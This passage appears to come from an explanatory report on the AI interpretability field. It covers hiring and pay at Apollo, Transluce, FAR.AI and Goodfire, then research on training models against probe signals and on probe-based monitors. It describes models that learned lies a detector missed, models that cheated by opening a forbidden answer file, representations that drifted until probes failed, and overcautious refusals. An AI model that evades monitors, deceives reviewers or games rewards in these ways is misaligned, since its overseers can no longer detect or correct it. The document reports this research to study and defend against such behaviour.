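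Only a general description is available of the five missing people at Apollo Research. Apollo told donors in 2023 that all six of its technical staff had done alignment research, and it said at its launch that many of the team had worked together before. It probably filled most of its first jobs through people its founders knew. Only three of the eight, Hobbhahn, Akin and Jérémy Scheurer, were still listed on Apollo's *Team* page in January 2026.

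### Three careers

Marius Hobbhahn's career is the clearest case of a short programme leading to a new organization. He did a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning, worked on forecasting at the research group Epoch, and joined MATS with Hubinger as his mentor. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo, and Hubinger gave it $100,000 from his Manifund budget, partly because he had seen Hobbhahn work. An advertisement for MATS quotes Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The quotation is promotional, but Hubinger's grant supports it. Hobbhahn has since become a MATS mentor.

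Lee Sharkey studied pre-clinical medicine and neuroscience at Cambridge and was a public health consultant at the World Health Organization, according to The Org. He then became a research engineer at Conjecture, a startup funded by well-known technology investors. Its founders and early staff were mostly former members of the open research group EleutherAI. Sharkey left to co-found Apollo, a nonprofit project, and moved in 2025 to Goodfire, a company that sells AI tools, where he continued his research on parameter decomposition. He seems to have cared more about whether an employer would support that research than whether it was a charity or a company.

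Scott Emmons helped to lead the nonprofit FAR.AI at its launch. MATS calls him a co-founder in *Scott Emmons*, but FAR.AI does not. After a doctorate at Berkeley, he became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, then left to work independently. Part of his research concerns the limits of interpretability as a safeguard. He showed that a model's activations can hide harmful behaviour from defences that monitor them.

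### Training places at the new organizations

By 2026, the organizations that had hired newcomers were also training them. MATS lists Apollo and Goodfire among its mentors' employers. At Transluce, the two founders and Chowdhury supervise fellows. According to MATS's *Transluce*, fellows get more than two hours of individual meetings a week, and their projects include interpretability tools, searching the records of AI agents, and more reliable automatic judges for Docent. Transluce asks for experienced software engineers or talented researchers who can start quickly, and calls machine learning experience "a bonus but not required". Fellows work on tools that Transluce uses, so the projects also let Transluce assess them as possible hires.

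FAR.AI trained junior researchers and engineers from the start, and its planned fellowships cover AI safety in general. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists eight people under events and programmes, so bringing others into the field has become a substantial part of its work.

For autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and for people who want to help the field grow. This was a reasonable bet, since its alumni had already founded several interpretability groups without such a track.

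### Pay

In 2023 Apollo budgeted $150,000 to $250,000 a year for each new researcher or engineer, to cover salary, benefits, a visa, computing and other overheads. Transluce later advertised an interpretability job, *Research Engineer*, at $250,000 to $500,000 plus benefits.

Apollo's range covers total cost, so it is not directly comparable with Transluce's salary range. Apollo told donors it planned on an average cost of $200,000. If a quarter of that went on overheads, the salary would be $150,000. The middle of Transluce's range is $375,000, or 2.5 times as much. Part of the difference is due to location, because Apollo was hiring in London and Transluce in San Francisco. Apollo said that many technical jobs at safety organizations in the San Francisco area started above $200,000.

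The increase in pay is still large. Transluce advertises a human resources job, People Operations Manager, at $150,000 to $200,000, about what Apollo had expected to spend on a researcher's salary and overheads combined. MATS pays its fellows at a rate of about $65,000 a year, plus housing and meals. A fellow who got the interpretability job at Transluce would earn almost four times as much in cash, even at the bottom of the range for that job.

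In 2023, Apollo compared itself with Anthropic's London office, where it said a software engineer earned £250,000 to £420,000 before shares (roughly $320,000 to $540,000 at the time). Transluce's pay range three years later overlaps heavily with this. Apollo also said that Redwood Research already tried to match the pay of large technology companies, so Transluce was not the first safety nonprofit to aim so high.

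Nonprofits cannot offer shares. Goodfire's *Our Series B* announced a valuation of $1.25 billion, at which a 0.1% stake would be worth $1.25 million on paper. Transluce nevertheless told donors that it regularly competes with leading AI companies for staff and wins, though it did not say how often it loses. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, was impressed that Transluce had attracted people with skills that AI companies usually get. He helps it recruit from his audience through 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*.

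### Trainees and jobs

MATS would train about 360 people a year if it ran three cohorts of about 120 fellows each. Interpretability is only one of its subjects, but if a fifth of the fellows studied it, MATS alone would train about 72 people a year in the field.

The new organizations could not employ that many people. In 2023 Apollo planned to make one to three offers for interpretability and two to four for behavioural evaluations. It had 15 full-time staff in the spring of 2024 and named 21 people on its team page in January 2026, a net increase of six in about 20 months. It must have hired more than six, because several people left, but by then it had no interpretability team. Transluce planned to grow much faster, from 20 to more than 40 employees in a year, but the new jobs included operations and governance.

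Most trainees who stay in the field must therefore work elsewhere. In the call for its ninth cohort, MATS reported more than 200 alumni across employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Others return to university or apply for their own grants.

In 2023, Apollo said it knew of many capable people who wanted to work on AI safety but could not find a job, and of others who moved from one short grant to the next. It wanted to hire some of them but did not have the money. It thought this lack of secure jobs put off people with families, who were often more experienced. It also said that having less than a year's funding could make it impossible to hire very senior staff.

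The jobs have also changed. When Apollo Research later recruited for Watcher, its monitoring product, it wanted product engineers, a security engineer and a customer-facing engineer. Ordinary software experience prepares people well for these jobs, but they don't replace research posts in interpretability.

### Did startups widen the field?

Startups brought in some people who would probably not have worked on interpretability otherwise. Before Goodfire, Ho and Balsam ran a recruiting company, and Myra Deng wrote software for an investment firm. Conjecture had earlier given salaried jobs to independent researchers. Most of the money from the investors who paid for these jobs was new to the field, since they were not choosing between Goodfire and a charity. Marcus Abramovitch, one of Apollo's donors, thought it much better for a researcher to work inside an organization than alone on a grant,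 and startups created more positions of that kind.

By its own account, Goodfire has drawn on people who were already working in interpretability or close to it. It says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as professors on leave. *Announcing our $50M Series A* quoted an investor who praised the team as "drawn from OpenAI and Google DeepMind", and *Senior Leadership* has since invited experienced leaders to get in touch. A professor on leave usually supervises fewer students, and Apollo lost the people who had led its interpretability research when Sharkey, and then Bushnaq and Braun, left.

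Nonprofits compete for the same people. Hubinger worried in 2023 that Apollo might attract researchers who would otherwise work on safety inside large AI companies, where they could study the most advanced models. Chowdhury left OpenAI, and Transluce says it has hired former DeepMind research scientists. Hume thought Apollo could avoid some of this competition because its London office could hire people who would struggle to get an American visa. Apollo has since also opened an office in San Francisco.

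Whether this movement harms the field depends on how it affects training. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so it loses about one place in each cohort when a mentor stops teaching. It loses none if a researcher moves to Goodfire and keeps mentoring, and the move may create new jobs. On the available evidence, startups have probably increased the number of interpretability jobs, but at the senior level they have mostly moved people between employers. Universities have the most to lose because they also train the students other employers want to hire.

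### Is a doctorate still needed?

Employers rarely seem to require a degree. In its advertisement for an interpretability researcher, Transluce asks for experience with training language models, good experimental design, original ideas and strong programming, but does not specify a degree. The Apply4U vacancy listed academic research alongside a short programme or a personal grant. Both employers accept evidence of good work in place of a qualification.

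People with doctorates still lead much of the research, including Hobbhahn, McGrath, Steinhardt, Schwettmann and Gleave. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who helped to lead FAR.AI's work on Sokoban, did a doctorate at Cambridge on Bayesian neural networks, then worked on interpretability at Redwood and later at FAR.AI (*Adrià Garriga-Alonso*). Sharkey is a partial exception because his profile still listed his doctorate as unfinished when he co-founded Apollo.

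This pattern may partly reflect age. People senior enough to found an organization in 2023 or 2024, when MATS was only a year or two old, began their careers when there were few ways to learn research other than a doctorate. Hobbhahn, the most prominent MATS fellow, also had a doctorate, and fellows without one have not had time to show whether they can reach the same positions.

A doctorate now looks optional for a first job, provided the applicant can show research of similar quality. That is hard to do without a doctorate, because a doctoral student has a supervisor, a salary and several years to produce such research, while a MATS fellow has 12 weeks and usually needs some research experience to get in.

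## Goodfire in 2026 and the dispute over training on internal signals

On 5 February 2026 Goodfire announced a $150 million Series B, three times the size of its Series A, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures and South Park Commons invested again, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Salesforce's investment arm and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part. Goodfire did not name Anthropic, which had invested in the Series A ten months earlier, but its list of investors ends with "and others".

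Goodfire planned to spend the money on two businesses. The first, which it calls intentional design, uses interpretability to control what a model learns during training and to monitor the model afterwards. The second is scientific discovery, which it had already promised at the Series A. It cites as a precedent a study McGrath co-wrote, which extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

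### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 Goodfire reported that it had found a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's by studying a model built by Prima Mente, a healthcare startup that was one of Goodfire's first customers. The model works with epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. Goodfire called the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data.

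That is the company's own assessment, which it repeated when announcing a funding round. No outside group seems to have confirmed the biomarkers yet. Confirmation matters more here than it did for Evo 2's features, because a new biomarker can't be checked against existing annotations.

Inspecting the model can show that it relies on a certain pattern, but confirming that the pattern indicates Alzheimer's disease requires samples from new patients, ideally from other hospitals. Patients and healthy volunteers often differ in age, or in how a laboratory handled their samples, and a model can use such differences without having learned anything about the disease. The finding is a promising hypothesis until someone tests it on new samples.

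### How a probe's score enters training

McGrath explained the other business in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay Goodfire published on the day of the announcement. Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, but the model also learns things from the data that nobody intended. In McGrath's example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate speech gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate.

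To see both effects, McGrath calculates how far the next training update would push the model in the direction of each sparse autoencoder feature that is active on the text. The list contains maths features, pirate features and some irrelevant ones, such as a feature for phrases that begin with "So". He wants developers to be able to choose which of these lessons the model keeps.

Goodfire's published experiments with language models mostly use a simpler tool, the probe. Training with a probe takes four steps:

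1. The model answers a prompt.
2. The probe reads the activations for that answer and gives a score, s, for some unwanted behaviour such as cheating.
3. The score lowers the reward from r to r′ = r − λs, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Training changes the model's weights so that answers with a high r′ become more likely.

A lot depends on whose activations the probe reads. If it reads those of the model in training, there are two ways to reduce the penalty, and Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate them. In simplified form, the gradient of the average score is:

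∇E[s] = E[s ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and E is an average over its answers. The first term changes which answers the model gives. The second changes a given answer's score by altering the activations behind that answer.

Suppose a model cheats in half of its answers, and the probe scores each of these 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.5. Training can lower the average to 0.1 by making the model cheat in only 10% of its answers. It can also leave the amount of cheating unchanged and alter the activations until each cheating answer scores 0.2. The penalty is the same in both cases, but only the first is useful, because the model cheats less.

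Developers can remove the second term by treating the score as a fixed number. They can also freeze a copy of the model before training starts, run each new answer through it, and apply the probe to the copy's activations. Goodfire used a frozen copy in its study of hallucinations (false claims presented as facts).

### The hallucination study

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, to hallucinate less. This kind of training is hard because someone has to check each claim the model makes. The researchers had another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, use web search to check the claims in a large set of Gemma's long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. They then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

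One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it in a separate context. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The researchers multiply these scores by the original Gemma's ratings for clarity and relevance, and use the result in the reward.

Probes made the training affordable. Prasad and colleagues estimate that judging the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800.

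The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, which Goodfire rounded to "half" in its Series B announcement. The reduction has three sources:

| Source | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10% |
| Corrections inside an answer prevent later errors | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the false claims themselves | 13% |

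If the original model made 100 false claims, the whole system would leave 42, but the trained model without the probes would still make about 90. Much of even the large middle figure comes from the system around the model. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on its website, reports that inserting the untrained Gemma's own corrections into the text was enough for a 24.9% reduction. To reach the 58% reduction, the system must also generate 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and choose the best.

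The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so its results did not come from saying less. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The main weakness is that the researchers used Gemini's verdicts both to train the probes and to measure the result, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would count as a success. They checked many cases by hand to limit this. The probes also caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 42% of those caught went uncorrected.

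### The objection to training on probes

Many safety researchers think developers should not train models on internal signals. If training rewards a model for a low probe score, the model may keep the bad behaviour but stop triggering the probe, which would then no longer alert the developer. This risk has made the practice "taboo among some researchers", according to Booth's *Time* article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

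Fel and colleagues, all at Goodfire, name earlier writers who raised this concern, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, two pairs of researchers (Gupta and Jenner, and Deeb and Roger), and McGrath himself, in a 2023 paper he wrote before founding the company. Scott Emmons's work on activations that evade monitors raises the same problem. McGrath attributes to Dario Amodei the related position that interpretability should serve as a test set, an independent check that developers keep out of training. Hobbhahn wanted developers to keep some of the methods that detect scheming out of training too.

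Suppose the pattern (1, 1, 1) in the three-neuron example stands for cheating instead of French, and a probe flags any activation whose average is above 0.5. If training moves cheating to the pattern (1, −1, 0), the average is 0 and the probe misses it. A new probe that subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 would find it.

In a worse case, cheating produces (1, −1, 0) half of the time and (−1, 1, 0) the other half, while honest work produces (0, 0, 0). The average activation is then the same for both, and a linear probe can catch only half of the cheating unless it also flags all the honest work. The information is still in the activations, though, and a later layer could recover it by squaring neuron 1.

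### Lie detectors at FAR.AI

The most direct test of the objection before Goodfire's work came from FAR.AI. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines whether a model trained with the help of a lie detector becomes honest or learns to lie without getting caught.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with some background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. A probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 5% of the examples, served as the lie detector. It helped to label the rest according to this scheme:

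| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

The scheme represents human reviewers who prefer a pleasant lie unless someone points it out. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama in two ways. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. In DPO, it learns only from the pairs of answers already in the dataset.

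With GRPO, the outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught. The models were mostly honest when it caught more than about 90% of lies, but more than 85% of their answers were deceptive when it caught less than roughly 70%. DPO was much safer, with deception rates under 25% for realistic detectors.

If a detector catches a share t of all lies, a lie earns an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. Honesty earns 1, so lying at random earns a higher average reward than honesty only if t is below one third. At 70%, the average lie earns −0.1. The GRPO models lied anyway, which makes sense only if they had learned which lies the detector would miss. GRPO lets a model discover this by trying different answers, whereas DPO gives it one fixed pair of answers per question.

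Penalizing the model for moving away from its original, mostly honest version also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed deception towards zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. At the weakest setting, the answers followed a template, with a remark about responding cautiously and then vague "initial reports".

Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model's activations, as Goodfire's probe does by running on a frozen copy. The trained models could not evade the detector by changing their own activations, but they did evade it by writing lies that it failed to detect from the original model's activations. A model can therefore still fool a probe on a frozen copy through the text it writes.

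The experiment was deliberately harsh, since it rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth. It used one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave do not rule out training with detectors, but they recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, methods like DPO that involve little exploration, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

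A probe can also fail as a reward even when deception is not involved. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), a Stanford course project by Yeung and Ramaswamy, found that a simple probe could identify a small model's correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly. When they added the same probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters, but the result is a good reason not to judge a probe's value as a reward by its accuracy before training.

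### Goodfire's reply

McGrath accepts that simple versions of the idea fail as the critics predict. He also thinks some ways of stopping a model from learning something, such as deleting the pirate direction from each training update, are bound to fail because the model will find another way to represent what the data require. His principle is to change what the training process rewards rather than work against it.

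His main evidence is the hallucination study. The frozen copy remained reliable over billions of tokens of training, and the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. Goodfire's explanation is that training could change the model's behaviour more easily than its representations. Prasad and colleagues are more cautious, writing that more training might change the outcome.

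McGrath responds to the test-set argument by proposing different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. A pre-release test runs only once, so it can use slower tools that take more compute, such as language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This would help most if the two kinds of tool failed in different ways. McGrath concedes that they may share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which would limit the test's independence. He also calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a leading model.

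### Cheating at number puzzles and chess

Fel and colleagues published some of that testing on 5 November 2026. In the experiment that attracted the most attention, they trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to combine given numbers into a target number. The researchers gave the model a range that included the target and told it not to open a separate file containing the exact number. The model could also work out the target without opening the file, because it was always the lowest number in the range.

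A correct answer on attempt n earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, so a correct first attempt earned 1 and a correct second attempt earned 0.9. Failure earned nothing. Opening the forbidden file was an easy way to get the full reward.

To discourage this cheating, the researchers ran a probe on every token of each attempt and kept the highest score. Within each group of 32 attempts, they subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by its standard deviation. They then multiplied this adjusted score by a weight, λ, of 0.4 and subtracted the result from the attempt's reward. For example, if 8 of the 32 attempts open the file, and the probe gives those attempts 1 and the others 0, the adjusted score is 1.73 for the cheats and −0.58 for the rest. A successful cheat's reward falls from 1 to 0.31, while the reward for an honest success on the second try rises from 0.9 to 1.13.

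Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With a penalty based on the probe, cheating almost disappeared, and the models solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly by the end. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. Removing the cheating attempts from the training data worked in only one of three runs.

The researchers then gave the models 512 chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file that contained the answer. None of the models had trained on chess in this experiment.

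| Model | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training on number puzzles | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty, probe on the model itself | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty, probe on a separate frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

This is an impressive transfer from one task to another, and the penalised models also cheated far less than the untrained one. The higher figure for the frozen model is harder to interpret because that model, Qwen3.6-35B, is much larger than the model in training. Its size may have helped more than the freezing did.

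More importantly, the experiment may not have needed a probe. A short script can detect that a model has opened a file, and the baselines did not include a direct penalty for doing so, which might have worked just as well. The probe should be more useful for catching cheating that nobody can define in advance. A direction taken from artificial examples of cheating on software tasks also worked on the number puzzles, which supports this.

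### What happened to the probes

Fel and colleagues also checked whether the original probes still worked after training. On the number puzzles, the probe began with a balanced accuracy of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. After 150 updates, its accuracy had fallen to 0.57 when training could lower the score by changing the activations, but only to 0.87–0.90 when it could not. A new linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every case.

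They found the same pattern when they trained models to avoid harmful answers. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| | Harmfulness score | Safe questions answered | Original probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Training through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one. The frozen copy preserved the monitor and nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model refused a fifth of the safe questions that the researchers had used to choose which version of the model to report. On other safe questions, it answered only 67%, down from 91% before training. Fel and colleagues describe this as "a few more refusals", which understates the drop.

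With longer training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy still scored as harmless. This is a milder form of the weakness that Cundy and Gleave's experiment exposed. The activations stayed readable, but the model learned to write useless text that scored well.

Another part of the paper penalises a model for relying on a concept and allows it to go on representing it. A model that screens job applications may have information about an applicant's gender, for example, but its decision shouldn't depend on it. One version of the penalty is:

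penalty = (a × g)²

Here a is how strongly the concept is active, and g is how much the decision would change if a rose slightly. The penalty is zero if the model ignores the concept (g = 0) or stops representing it (a = 0). In a test on bird photographs, this penalty erased information about the background from the model's last layer, while a penalty on g alone left it readable.

Fel and colleagues used the combined penalty against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. OLMo 3, an open model, becomes more sycophantic during one stage of its training, although a language model classified fewer than 1% of the examples in that stage as sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples hardly helped. The penalty kept sycophancy close to its earlier level, and the model still learned most of what it was supposed to. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion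 parameters. This result supports training on internal signals more strongly than the number puzzles do, because the data contained no obvious behaviour to penalise.

The paper does not refute the objection, because in several experiments the probes stopped detecting some concepts. These concepts moved to a new direction, disappeared from a layer, or took a form that only a nonlinear probe could read. In a simplified mathematical model, a blocked concept starts to return immediately, and it returns faster the more it helps with the task. The paper also provides evidence that researchers can usually find the concept again, but they need new labelled examples and must suspect that the old probe has failed. This would be much harder if a model behaved well whenever anyone collected examples.

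Nobody has published a test at the scale where the dispute matters most. Booth estimates that the models in these experiments are about 1/300th the size of the leading systems. Thomas Fel told him that larger models should have cleaner representations, which would make the method easier to apply. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote *Mechanistic?* and is now at Boston University, said the method "could be a breakthrough", but that its practical use depends on whether the gains justify the work of finding and interpreting the right patterns.

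### The monitoring product

In October 2026, Goodfire also released a monitoring product with a reported detection rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 8.7%.

As with Apollo's deception probes, how useful those rates are depends on how common bad sessions are. If 1% of 10,000 sessions are bad, the monitor flags 94 of the 100 bad ones. It also flags 8.7% of the 9,900 good ones, or about 861. Only 94 of the 955 flags are right, which is about one in ten. The 1% is an assumption, and the result changes a lot with it:

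| Bad sessions | Correct flags per 10,000 sessions | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 940 | 783 | 55% |
| 1% | 94 | 861 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 869 | 1% |

Flags can be useful even if only one in ten is correct, because a reviewer who reads only the flagged sessions will see 94% of the bad ones while reading fewer than a tenth of the total. But the flags would be too unreliable for shutting down customers' sessions automatically. If 1% of sessions are bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.95% for half of the flags to be right.

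A second check would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would keep 88 of the 94 correct flags and only 75 of the 861 false alarms, so 54% of the remaining flags would be right. But two monitors that read the same activations are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

The dispute over training also affects customers who buy monitors based on probes. They need to know whether anyone has trained the model against similar probes, and whether the monitor's accuracy was measured before or after that training.

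### Are neurons already easy to interpret?

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, published an essay called *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. He argued that most neurons have one main function and that the field had misread the evidence for superposition, which he had helped to promote. This was Goodfire's most widely discussed claim of the year, though it was unrelated to training.

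One of Cammarata's examples is a famous neuron in an image model that responds to animals' faces and to the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes, whereas researchers had taken it as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. People can find a link between almost any two things, so his description needs to be tested on other pictures. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

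Cammarata calls the process behind such neurons recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones. He describes one in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron seemed to respond to words starting with "pr", some encoded web addresses and bits of Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that they also contained "pr" words.

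In the three-neuron example, by contrast, neuron 1 responds to both French and legal terms only because the layer has too few neurons to give each its own. If Cammarata is right, real neurons are rarely like that, and researchers may not need a sparse autoencoder to separate their meanings. Transluce had already found single neurons useful in 2024, but it did not claim that superposition was wrong.

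Three percentages from his work became well known:

| Model | Year | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons he had managed to interpret, out of 307,200 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, in preliminary audits | roughly 90% |

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the gap between them should not be read as progress. The 2023 project at OpenAI scored written descriptions by how well they predicted a neuron's activations. The 2026 figures rest on judgements about whether a neuron has one main meaning, even if it also has minor ones. A neuron can easily pass the later test and fail the earlier one if its main meaning is clear but its weaker activity is hard to predict. The Qwen figure also counts poles, the positive and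 negative sides of a neuron's range, so a neuron with a different meaning on each side can count as two successes.

The GPT-2 sample of 500 neurons is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Who decides whether a neuron has one main meaning, and how strictly, matters more.

Some readers were euphoric, including Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he warned more cautiously that Cammarata could be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them. Interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were generally calmer than the enthusiasts at OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in his newsletter, thezvi, thought the work was good but that some people had badly oversold it. He pointed out that the 1.7% and the 90% are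 not comparable, and did not think interpretability was close to being solved.

Neel Nanda doubted that understanding most of what each neuron does would add up to a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. Both neurons would have sensible labels, but neither label would reveal the plan. Some neurons may also lack a clear label. If 90% of neurons have one clear job and a computation passes through 20 neurons chosen at random, the chance that all 20 are clear is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

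Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, because each neuron a researcher understands limits what its neighbours can mean. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He suggests that this approach might be most of what the field needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

Cammarata's essay also raises a difficulty for Goodfire's work on training. He thinks deceptive behaviour in a model probably comes from many smaller parts, which researchers will understand only by mapping the whole network. If so, a probe that reduces deception to a single score will miss some of those parts, and a model trained against that score could keep using them.

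## Company or nonprofit, and independence from AI developers

Goodfire produces most of the evidence for the methods it sells. Customers can at least test the product before buying it, but readers of an outside assessment of an AI model can rarely repeat the work. They have to consider who controls the assessor, who pays it and what it has agreed not to publish.

Goodfire, Leap Labs and Guide Labs began as companies, while FAR.AI and Transluce are nonprofits. Apollo began as a charitable project and, like Goodfire, is now a public benefit corporation.

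### What the legal form changes

A nonprofit has no owners, so giving it money doesn't give anyone a vote on its decisions. Its donors still have influence because they can stop giving. FAR.AI, for example, would probably have to shrink if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

In a company, the shareholders normally elect the directors. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must also weigh a public purpose, but they largely decide how much weight to give it. The mission on Goodfire's website, to understand and design superintelligent AI, would cover almost anything the company might sell. Apollo reserves board seats for directors who may put its mission first, but this is a limited safeguard. With one seat of three, or two of six, these directors can object to a decision, but the others can outvote them.

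A nonprofit needs to cover its costs, whereas a startup eventually has to return to its investors a multiple of what they invested. If the investors who bought into Goodfire at a valuation of $1.25 billion hope to triple their money, the company must become worth $3.75 billion, assuming it issues no more shares. If buyers value such companies at ten times annual revenue, Goodfire needs $375 million a year. At Ember's old prices, that would take about 7,600 customers, each using the full allowance day and night. The multiple of ten is an assumption, but Goodfire clearly needs far larger contracts than Ember's public service offered. The developers of the largest models are among the few customers who could sign them.

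Nonprofits can sell to developers too. In its first year, while still a charitable project, Apollo Research had a contract with the UK's AI Safety Institute to develop tests for deception. It also looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's fine-tuning service before the service was released. About a fifth of Transluce's income is earned rather than donated. But a nonprofit with enough donations can turn down a customer without letting down investors, because it has none.

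An organization's contracts determine what it may publish more than its legal form does. METR, a nonprofit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it (METR, 2026). In return, METR could use a version of the model without its usual restrictions and read its raw chain of thought. A right of approval lets a developer hold back a whole report, not just remove confidential details.

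Companies have an extra reason for secrecy because publishing a method helps competitors. But Goodfire, a company, released the sparse autoencoders behind Ember, while Apollo at first kept its interpretability work private even though it was a nonprofit project.

A startup can usually hire faster than a nonprofit because it raises large sums and can offer shares. When Apollo was a nonprofit project, it lost candidates partly because it could not make firm offers in time. But nonprofits with large grants can also grow quickly. Transluce planned to double its staff in a year, and FAR.AI's largest grant pays for its research team and other programmes over three years.

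Companies and nonprofits differ most when someone wants to buy them. Goodfire's shareholders could sell it to an AI developer. Transluce is a charity, so it has no shares to sell and can't simply give its assets to private owners. Even Apollo had to buy its own nonprofit's intellectual property when it became a company. A developer could still hire a nonprofit's researchers, which might give it most of what it wanted. Apollo lost the people who led its interpretability research without being acquired.

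### The money raised

| | Equity | Grants and donations | Announced commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $207 million | None known | None known |
| FAR.AI | None | $39.1 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, 2021–2025 | Over $30 million for 2025, mostly the same money as in the previous column |
| Apollo | Seed round of undisclosed size | About $4.5 million in the early grants and donations described above | None known |
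| Transluce | None | About $6.9 million in 2024 | None known |

Goodfire's total funding consists of the $7 million seed round that Deng announced, the $50 million Series A that Goodfire announced in 2025, and the $150 million round that SiliconANGLE reported in *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

The other rows are less complete. FAR.AI's figure covers the grants from one funder listed earlier, some of which run for two or three years, and leaves out the $12 million that FAR.AI passes on to outside researchers. Apollo's figure leaves out payments for its services. Transluce's figure covers only its first, partial financial year. The table omits Transluce's later $11 million fundraising target because it is not money raised.

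Even so, Goodfire has raised about four times as much as the grants and donations in the table put together. It also did not have to spend that money on what a charity thought most important for safety. It could hire for genomics or materials science if those looked like better businesses, and it did so.

### The best case for each form

The strongest argument for a company is that its customers might use interpretability where it matters. A nonprofit can publish a good method that no developer ever applies to its largest models, whereas a company has to persuade developers to use its tools, fix whatever makes them impractical, and keep them working when the models change. A company can also fund this work with money that would not otherwise have gone to safety research. Goodfire's work for Rakuten is a small example, because the detector had to be cheap and work on real Japanese messages.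 Another experiment on GPT-2 would have taught researchers less about those problems.

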